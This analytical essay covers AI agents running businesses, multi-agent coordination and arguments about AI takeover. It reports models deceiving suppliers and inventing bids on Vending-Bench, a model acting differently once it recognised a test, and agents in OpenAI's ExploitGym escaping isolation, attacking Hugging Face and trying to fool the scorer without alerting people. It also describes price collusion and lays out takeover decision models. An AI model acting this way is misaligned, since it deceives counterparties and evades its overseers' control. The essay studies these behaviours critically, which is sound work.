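By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines, six models to run them and more than 500 customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at over 14,000 dollars but does not give a profit figure. The company then opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, in April 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month and gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude models, 100,000 dollars and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the goods, advertised for staff and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off.

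etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that about 60,000 dollars remained after five months. The shop had taken in about 20,000 dollars, and the AI itself had cost about as much. Revenue of 4,000 dollars a month would not cover the rent even if the goods were free. Since the revenue and the AI bill roughly cancel out, five months' rent, 37,500 dollars, accounts for nearly the whole fall in the balance. That leaves almost nothing for stock and the wages of two full-time workers. Andon Labs presumably paid some of these costs separately, so the true loss is probably larger.

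Luna's pricing did not help, since it priced a history of the atomic bomb at 48 dollars when the book normally sells for 25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to an SFGate reporter's account of a shop with no customers. But people at Andon Labs signed the lease, and a human manager with 4,000 dollars of monthly sales would also have lost money there.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker still suited the job. News Anyway reports that Luna then recommended dismissal and that people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. But LobsterBlog, drawing on an article in TIME, reports that Luna first proposed a formal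 warning and changed its advice only after a manager made clear what outcome they wanted. If that is right, a person effectively made the decision. Luna was still lenient in July, when it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and recorded "no issue" after another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

People do much of the work in this shop besides serving customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. A monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. The company has also stepped in several times because Luna overlooked labour law. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna, claims that most of Luna's dozens of daily decisions need no human input and that it consults a human "Board" when stuck. Logs that separate the two kinds of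 decision would be better evidence than Luna's own description.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. In May 2026, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) gave a cheerful report after two weeks, though curiosity may have brought in many of the first customers. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona's purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs though the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

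In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind these businesses, to outsiders. A person sets a general direction, and a supervising agent hands out tasks to other agents that have email, a phone and a bank account. iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that the company's own machines, shop, café and radio stations run on Pion and still lose money.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own companies and run them in the real world, competing for the largest profit. In December 2026, eight of the companies on its page, including one that offers same-day funeral programmes, had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 between them. Most new companies lose money at first, but these had also found hardly any customers.

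### Higher scores and worse manners

The simulated businesses have done far better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test that lasts a full simulated year and adds cheating suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final account balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 8,017 dollars, according to BusinessDay. By September GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 15,515 dollars over five runs, give or take 1,074, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 5 averaged 11,182, give or take 2,094, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 245 dollars less, a gap too small to rank the two reliably. The best model of early 2025 had sometimes sold nothing.

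Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average. Nobody has earned that much in the simulation, and the person who played the original version made less than the best model. The gap therefore shows how far the agents fall short of a very good plan, not of an ordinary shopkeeper.

In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models averaged less when competing with each other than when running alone. GPT-6 Sol fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Grok 4.7 from $10,537 to $7,930, and Opus 5.5 from $9,235 to $8,094.

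Some of the money came from misconduct. None of those three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Better-behaved models have sometimes made less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8, which earned less than earlier models, while Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports some return to the earlier misconduct. Dishonesty is probably more profitable in a simulated year than in a real town, where suppliers talk to one another and the shop hopes to stay in business.

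### Testing in the real world

Brooks thought that testing in simplified surroundings hides the difficult parts, and the shops partly support this view. The simulation gives every product some usual sales, so demand exists before the agent does anything. Luna and the invented companies had to attract customers first, and most of them failed. The original simulation also had nobody who would spend weeks persuading an agent to give up its stock. Anthropic gives the variety of unexpected situations as one reason for running a real shop.

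Andon Market has produced one result in five months, while a simulated run of the original test took five to ten hours. Measuring reliability requires comparing several runs, and opening several real shops to do that is impractical. The two kinds of test have also improved each other. For example, Andon Labs used lessons from its real machines to make the simulated suppliers less reliable.

Unlike Brooks's robots, a language model can suspect that it is in a simulator. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a report by Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test in November and recalled how the paper on it set prices and demand. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It finished twelfth after placing small orders, missing the wholesale discounts and bargaining weakly. Suspicion may not have caused the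 timid trading, but the score of a model that suspects a test is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

### Brittle plans or missing ones?

The failures in these businesses fall into five groups, and only some of them resemble the brittleness that Brooks found in sense-model-plan-act robots.

| Failure | Example | Closest to | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state of things | Stocking goods before they arrive; forgetting the attendance policy | Brittleness in the first case, lack of memory in the second | Looking again; a reminder to search the records |
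| Accepting bad deals | Discounts for nearly every customer | Lack of planning | Visible costs, stricter prompts |
| Not checking results or assumptions | Eggs for a café without a stove | Brittleness | Compulsory checks, staff who speak up |
| Inventing information | A payment account that didn't exist | Neither | Tools that supply the true record, probably |
| Weak long-term pricing | Coke Zero beside a free supply | Lack of planning | Newer models, at least in simulation |

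The delivery mistake fits Brooks's complaint best. The agent acted on a prediction that the goods would be there in the morning, when it could have checked the storeroom first. But the helper's error message was an accurate observation, and the agent still kept its prediction and blamed the system. More sensing would not have been enough unless the agent was also willing to drop a belief that the evidence contradicted. Mona made the same mistake with the eggs. It ordered for a typical café, but the baristas knew that this one could not boil eggs.

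Luna's patience with late workers was nearly the opposite fault. Each reply was kind and defensible by itself, and the pattern appeared only across weeks of records. Nothing in the shop on a given morning would remind Luna of a rule written in April. Kirsh identified this limit on acting from cues, and Luna ran into it even though the rule was in its own memory. Storing more would not have helped, just as a larger context window did not help GPT-4o mini. Luna had no reason to check its memory until a person gave it one.

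Claudius was also too reactive in giving discounts. It gave the latest message more weight than the goal of making a profit. Anthropic attributes this to the model's training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. An AI supervisor with the same training had the same weakness. A rule such as a minimum price stays the same however persuasive the customer is, but people could still talk Claudius out of following it.

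It is harder to say whether the situated robotics critique covers Claudius's inventions. Shakey's model of the world could be out of date, but its contents came from the programmers or the camera. Claudius recorded a meeting in its notes that never happened, then used that meeting to explain its behavior to customers. Observing the world more often cannot correct an agent that records its own inventions as observations. It seems safer to keep balances, costs and payment details in a system that the agent can read but not rewrite.

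Under the four conditions, a small shop is a fairly easy place for an agent to work. Stock and demand change slowly compared with an agent that answers within minutes, sales figures arrive daily, and the shop can reverse a price change. That is probably why simple records and checklists helped so much in the second phase of Project Vend. The difficulties come from how people respond to the agent, and from decisions that take months to show results or that nobody can undo, such as a lease. Checking the stock in April could not have shown Luna whether the street had enough buyers for candles and art books at the shop's prices. A trial on a market stall might have shown this for much less than three years' rent.

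The pump firm could immediately copy the easy remedies and forbid its agent to sell any pump below cost. This rule would stop a dealer from persuading the agent to sell at a loss, but it would also block a deliberate price cut meant to win customers from the larger rival. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs to forecast how the dealer and the rival will behave.

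## Could an AI act as many local agents instead of one planner?

The pump firm could run 300 copies of its agent, one for each dealer, and let each copy inspect its dealer's warehouse by video, listen to complaints and set the price. A copy that had watched a warehouse fill up would not mistake stockpiling for new customers.

An AI that acted as many local copies would avoid much of what Brooks and Hayek disliked about central control, because each copy would act on what it could observe without waiting for central instructions. Companies that delegate already get this benefit, but their managers may hide information to protect their careers, like the Soviet manager who understated what his factory could make. Copies of one AI might all want the same thing, which would give them less reason to mislead each other.

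Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, takes the idea much further in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would set each product's strategy, review the code and answer customers, while a central AI absorbed what they learned. He argues that this company would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when people act for someone whose aims they don't share.

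Patel is only 25 per cent sure that such firms will work roughly this way. He also assumes AIs that can do almost anything a person can, so experiments with today's agents can't refute his prediction, though they can show which advantages come automatically with copying.

### What copies share

Copies share their weights, the numbers set by training, so they have the same general knowledge, skills and habits. But each copy has its own context, the text it is working from, which includes its instructions and a record of what it has done. If one copy learns that a rival is offering free repairs, the other 299 won't know until they read a message from it. Agents now mostly exchange text, though Patel expects future copies to exchange their internal states directly.

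Copies can write to everyone quickly, but reading all the messages takes many tokens. Suppose each of the 300 copies writes a 500-token report every day. If every copy reads every report, they read 45 million tokens a day in total. If one central copy reads the reports and sends everyone a 1,000-token summary, the total falls to 450,000. But the central copy must then reduce 150,000 tokens to 1,000, and it may leave out that one dealer has rented a second warehouse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this kind of loss part of a "coordination tax".

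Even when copies can talk freely, they may not use what each of them knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups running on most of the Claude models chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of 400 trials, and groups running on Mythos 5 in about 85 per cent. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

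Anthropic notes that groups of people also fail by discussing what everyone already knows. The result counts against the part of Hayek's argument that concerns combining knowledge. The copy at each dealer can use its own knowledge to set that dealer's price, but a decision to build a new factory depends on facts scattered among all 300 dealers. Mythos 5 scored much better, which suggests that stronger models will have less trouble combining such facts.

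Agents can also coordinate through shared work, much as the layers of Brooks's robots communicated through the world. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* summarises Anthropic's account of a team of Claude agents that took about two weeks to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long. The agents recorded the state of the work in the code and its test results, which any of them could check. Anthropic was reporting on its own agents, and few business problems have tests as clear as a compiler's.

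### When extra agents help

In 2025 Anthropic built a research tool in which a lead agent divides a question among helpers that search the web at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the tool scored 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own test. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the tool divided the list among its helpers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

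Much of the gain came from using more tokens. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a test of difficult web searches, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance.

Kim and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, task and organization, giving teams and lone agents the same total budget, tools and prompts. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a lone agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a lone agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results.

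Kim and colleagues show whether a team is a better use of a fixed budget, while Anthropic's tool is an example of what a larger budget can achieve. An AI with plenty of money might not care that its copies were inefficient, but more money would not make the steps of a plan independent of one another.

Anthropic also found that helpers needed a stated objective, a format for the answer and clear limits on their task. When the lead agent sent short instructions, one helper researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Moltke's officers could work from brief orders because they already understood their situation and their commander's purpose. Identical weights did not give the helpers that understanding, because it was in the lead agent's context.

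Extra agents also mean extra chances to fail. Suppose $n$ agents each do one part of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability $p$, and one wrong part ruins the result. If a reviewer catches a share $d$ of the errors, the job fails with probability

$$1-\big(1-p(1-d)\big)^n$$

Suppose 20 agents each err independently 1 per cent of the time, and any uncaught error makes the job fail. The job then fails 18 per cent of the time without a reviewer, and 5 per cent of the time with a reviewer who catches three errors in four. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect: errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and unchecked, and 4.4 times when they were centrally coordinated. But the reviewer has to read every agent's work, so it can become the kind of bottleneck that decentralization is supposed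 to remove.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) conducted the best-known study of these failures. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that they collected over 1,600 records of agent teams at work and, with expert annotators, identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 of them. The failures fall into three groups, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the checks on the finished work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models "will be insufficient" and that good design requires an understanding of organizations. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough either.

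A later experiment suggests that they underrated how much better models would help. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. The choice of model made a large difference to the results, while telling the agents which teams to form or appointing one of them chief executive made little. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the program and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because the agents avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. All the games were bad, so the experiment measures how well the agents worked together more than what they achieved.

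Letting agents choose their own work was more successful when the parts of the job were independent. Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately on assigned sections found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside those sections, and within them the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so the group seems to have gained mostly from being free to search where it expected to find flaws. This is a benefit of local decisions, but in a task where the agents did not depend on one another's results.

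### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

A much larger group formed in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, study the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

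*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the board to an agent whose task was impossible because of a flaw in the test. The agent posted a few words asking for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents were posting. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

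The agents then divided up the work. An agent with the same task as the founder but more budget left asked for the founder's notes and became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. When the attack started, other coordinators took over and assigned agents to "lanes".

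Nobody had given the agents rules for working together, so they made their own. A file could have an owner, and an agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to stop a proposal. Some agents created mailboxes when the main list grew too long, and some began signing messages after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. In one case the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown and, when nobody vetoed it, put up a backup, as a good officer under mission command might have done. The owner accepted this when it returned.

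The rules also broke down. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. A third used two earlier events to predict when the agents' computers would next restart and persuaded others to hurry, but the computers did not restart then.

The agents' most wasteful mistake was a false belief that most of them seem to have shared. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they obtained the answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have just submitted their answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how it worked.

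More communication didn't correct the belief. The agents exchanged thousands of messages a day but had almost no evidence about whether it was true, partly because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so the others could not ask it what had happened. Some agents gave up their own chances of success to run experiments that might send back information about the scorer, but the group still didn't learn the truth during the period under investigation.

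The group was also less robust than its size suggests. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it, most of them leaving other projects. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons. They included all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, though disappointing results also contributed.

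Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached milestones that one long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they admit it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Their evidence for how the group organized itself is still strong, because they could trace almost any message on the main board to the agent that wrote it.

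### Mistakes that every copy makes

The belief about the scorer was probably easy to share because similar models had read the same paper. Anthropic also found agents behaving alike in smaller experiments. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of a project the same name. In another, agents competing to get jobs through a computer with limited capacity all began sending requests repeatedly. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The trading accounts that bought one coin within the same hour are a commercial example.

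Shared errors make copies much less useful for checking one another. Suppose an agent answers a type of question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If five agents err independently and vote, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, and the majority of a hundred such agents would almost never be wrong. Now suppose the agents are copies, and half of each copy's errors come from their shared training, so all the copies make those errors together. The majority of five copies is right 89 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 90 per cent.

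Discussion can make this worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents later in a chain stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

An AI could reduce the problem by giving its copies different information. The 300 copies at the dealers would already differ somewhat in what they see, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike than those in its experiments. But different information does not remove a bias that comes from the weights. The AI could also use different models, but then it could no longer assume that all its agents had the same goals.

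Copies are also a poor substitute for competitors. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game in which each sold the same product and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The owner would learn little about what anything is worth from prices that copies set this way.

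### Copies with different orders

Copies of a model can have different goals even though they share the same weights. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce.

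The agents on the message board behaved very differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they did not free-ride, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The structure of their goals probably explains much of the difference. A general way to beat the test would have helped every agent on the board, while only one programming language could win. At the pump firm, two copies whose dealers sell in the same town would be closer to the programming language case if each had orders to increase its own dealer's sales.

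Telling each copy to pursue only the firm's profit would still leave the problem of dividing a limited budget. Suppose each of the 300 copies finds that a discount costing 2,000 dollars would bring in 3,000 dollars within a year. Every copy is right, but together the discounts cost 600,000 dollars and the firm has only 200,000 to spare, so someone has to choose which 100 to fund. The copies could report their expected returns and let a central copy fund the best. If they shared the goal, they would have no reason to exaggerate, which would be an advantage over a company of people. This advantage depends on the copies' goals staying identical while each spends months hearing one dealer's side.

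Brooks's robot Allen had no overall aim that its layers could misunderstand. Copies of an AI that know the purpose of their work can handle cases nobody foresaw, but they can also interpret that purpose differently from one another, or agree on an interpretation their owner never intended.

Companies face the same risks and have had much longer to develop remedies, such as audits, reputations and courts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that groups of agents often fail in ways that resemble the failures of human teams, but that these failures can be more common. Patel thinks the market provides another check, because losses eventually show that a firm's plans have drifted from what customers want. He doubts that one giant firm will necessarily take over the whole economy, partly because a firm that grows too large may lose this check.

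He also admits that the principal-agent problem would reappear, in a worse form, between the AIs that run the company and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing about what the AIs were doing. Some of the truces Anthropic reported are a small example of this problem. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a speed contest, and the losers gave up the languages they had orders to use. This was a sensible way to end the conflict, but the choice belonged to the people who gave the orders.

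The message board case is more serious. OpenAI had not given the agents a common aim, but hundreds of them adopted one and kept to it for days. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none of them tried to.

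## Does gaining power require a detailed plan?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no long-term plan, and they misjudged the test they were trying to beat. A sceptic could find this reassuring, since such agents seem unlikely to outplan governments. The sceptic's full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gaining decisive power, meaning so much that nobody else could stop or remove the agent, takes a long and detailed plan.
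2. Nobody can model the social world well enough to make such a plan.
3. A long plan made from a poor model fails.
4. Intelligence alone therefore does not give an agent decisive power.

The second premise extends Brooks's criticism of models of rooms to models of societies, and the third premise describes brittleness. The first premise has no counterpart in robotics, so the robots' track record gives no reason to believe it.

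### Who makes the argument?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a person, or even of a crow, so the question of power never arises. They think the only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They hold that nobody can model the brain well enough because it is a complex system, like the weather or the stock market. The parts and boundaries of such systems keep changing, and small differences can grow into large ones. In their view the modelling is mathematically impossible, so faster computers would not help.

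In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that a superhuman AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Lee accepts that AI may come to surpass people but doubts that it would take over. He thinks wars, elections and living organisms are too complex for any mind to predict, so an AI would have to run experiments, which take time and resources. He also thinks chess is a misleading comparison because both players see the whole board and start with equal forces, while a rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies have.

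Lee's review does not mention Hayek, but other writers apply Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge directly to AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots* argues that no AI could gather what millions of people know, so no AI could dominate them. Citing chaos theory, it adds that even an all-knowing AI could not forecast the weather for the day after tomorrow.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity, argue that an AI's skill at a task does not by itself give it power over anything, and that people can decide how much control to grant it. They also expect AI to forecast events such as elections only slightly better than trained people, because much of what decides these events can't be known beforehand.

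A machine as generally intelligent as a person would refute Landgrebe and Smith, but Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that such a machine exists and still doubt that it would gain much power.

### Is an imperfect model good enough?

Landgrebe and Smith make the strongest claim and have the most trouble defending it. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show at most that no known mathematics can model complex systems, when they need to show that no mathematics ever could. The proof that no program can decide whether any given program will eventually stop derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof, and they rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they rely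 on describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an approximation must fail, because its results diverge exponentially from reality. This is true for a forecaster who makes no further observations, but frequent observation can keep the errors small even when the model is badly wrong. Rapaport seems to misread the claim as being about computing time, when it is about the size of the errors.

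Landgrebe and Smith (2022) also argue that people cope with complex systems and that a machine could do so only with an adequate model. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) asks whether people really cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If acting on flawed forecasts counts as coping, flawed models should be enough for a machine too. If it doesn't, people can't cope either, and a machine could fail to cope and still match them.

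Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people often cope without a forecast, as when they notice a dark sky and go indoors. Brooks would agree, but his robots also coped without forecasts. Allen, for example, avoided people without predicting where they would walk. If a creature can get by without a full model of its world, the impossibility of such a model does not prevent us from building the creature.

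Simon's other reply is that the builder of an intelligent machine does not have to emulate any particular brain. In the same way, nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Simon is less convincing when he cites NASA's recent asteroid missions as a sign that people can find good enough approximations when they want to, because an asteroid does not change its behaviour when a spacecraft approaches.

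Landgrebe and Smith's claims about language have also held up poorly. According to Rapaport, they thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data that a neural network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now converse on almost any subject. They still make mistakes that a person would not, but so far they have not needed the kind of model that Landgrebe and Smith considered necessary.

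The milder version of the second premise, that wars and elections are very hard to predict, is much easier to believe. A critic commenting on an earlier essay by Lee at Understanding AI argued that a planner with incomplete information can still plan as it would in chess, by assigning a probability to each thing its opponent might do and choosing the action with the best expected result. The critic's examples were a program that plays the war game StarCraft better than almost all people, and skyscrapers, which engineers can build without having a few collapse first.

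The method is sound, but it requires a way to estimate the probabilities. The StarCraft program could learn them by playing against versions of itself as often as its builders liked, under rules that never changed. Engineers know how steel behaves, and it doesn't change its behavior in response to their plans. Nobody can fight a war or take over a rival company thousands of times to learn the odds. The second premise is therefore most plausible for single events among opponents and least plausible for frequent events.

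Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting has a similar limit. An AI only slightly better than the best people at predicting elections would gain little from any one election. But a small advantage can be worth a lot to an agent that acts very often, as the trading firms show.

### Power without much foresight

The English East India Company is a counterexample to the first premise. It received its charter in 1600 to trade with Asia, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Its directors in London often opposed further expansion, and in 1784 Parliament condemned schemes of conquest in India. But a letter from London took about half a year to arrive, and the company's officers kept fighting wars and making alliances. By the 1850s it ruled most of the subcontinent, directly or through dependent princes. No one had planned this in 1600. Many other trading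 companies failed, so the case shows only that such growth can happen without a long-term plan, not that it is likely.

Some gains require little foresight because they are useful whatever happens next. Suppose the pump firm has 200,000 dollars, which it could spend on a warehouse in a town where somebody may open a large factory. The warehouse will be worth 500,000 dollars if the factory opens and 50,000 if it does not. Buying it beats keeping the cash, on average, only if the chance $p$ that the factory opens satisfies

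$$500{,}000\,p + 50{,}000\,(1-p) > 200{,}000$$

which means $p$ must be more than one third. The firm has to predict the factory to justify the warehouse, but it can keep the money without predicting anything. A good reputation with banks is useful in the same general way, and so is a position that lets somebody make decisions.

An agent that collected such advantages one at a time would proceed much as Lindblom thought governments should, taking small steps and checking the results. It would not need to know in advance how it would use its power, or even that it would gain much.

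This route is hard because everyone else wants money and trust too. Suppose a company run by an AI owns one ten-thousandth of the world's wealth and grows by 15 per cent a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3 per cent. It would own half of the world's wealth after about 84 years, or after about 25 years if it grew by 50 per cent a year. Few companies keep up even the slower rate for that long, and even the Medallion fund has stayed small. An agent without foresight has to be much better than its competitors at ordinary business for a long time, and the AI-run shops are still losing money.

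Lee's objections also apply here. According to a comment that quotes it, his earlier essay predicted a "pluralistic and competitive economy" rather than one dominant AI. In the discussion below the essay, a reply that appears to be his says people are most easily persuaded by those they trust, and an AI starts with no friends. This is a good point about an AI that approaches strangers, but it is weaker for one that has managed a company's accounts for two years and seldom made a mistake, because its colleagues would have good reason to trust it.

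People may also hand over power without the AI having to win it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its writer's views and not the institute's. It describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI traders. One firm studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows them all without review. If the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can trade far more often, and competition pushes other firms to copy it. On this account, the AI doesn't need a plan to gain power, or even a wish for it.

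The example assumes the AI is already reliable. If it is not, a firm that obeys it blindly may fail as quickly as Knight Capital did. Businesses can also benefit from the software while keeping some checks, as Anthropic's shop did when a person approved every purchase. But firms will probably relax such checks as mistakes become rarer, since approvals take time.

Each transfer of authority is small, but not always reversible. MIRI gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Saving 100 was normal before the hospital installed the AI, but removing it afterwards would mean letting 100 more people die every week. A step that the agent could easily abandon may be hard for people to undo because they have reorganized their work around it.

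### What would a takeover attempt require?

Gradual gains might never add up to decisive power if others can still reverse them. An agent that wanted such power might eventually have to act openly against people who would resist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described when trying to take over the world would be rational from an AI's own point of view.

The AI would have to be able to plan, base its behaviour on its plans, and keep to a plan once it had chosen one. It would also have to consider takeover among its options, and care about results in the world over a period long enough for the takeover to succeed and be of use. For example, an AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from taking over the world next year.

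Finally, its best takeover plan would have to be more attractive to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith lists five things that affect this choice, and a simple formula can combine them. The AI attempts the takeover if

$$p\,(S-I) + (1-p)\,F > B$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $S$ is how much the AI values having taken over, and $I$ is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way. $F$ is the value to the AI of a failed attempt, and $B$ is the value of its best alternative to attempting a takeover. Suppose $S-I$ is 100 and $F$ is 0. An AI whose alternative is worth 90 should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of succeeding. If it expects people to shut it down soon, its alternative might be worth only 10, and a plan with an 11 per cent chance of success would be good enough.

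Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that some AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If so, $p$ is close to 1, the risk of failure hardly matters, and the AI can choose a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a slight preference for ruling would be enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is harder, whether the AI would attempt it depends on the details of what it wants. The sceptic's second and third premises are reasons to think takeover is harder than the classic argument assumes.

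They are also at their strongest here, because a single decisive move fails every one of the four conditions for acting safely without a good model:

| | Gradual gains | One decisive move |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Usually slow enough to adjust | Opponents react while the plan is under way |
| When results show | After each step | Mostly when it is too late to change the plan |
| Can the agent undo a mistake? | Often | No |
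| Do others respond? | Yes, mostly as customers and competitors | Yes, with every means they have |

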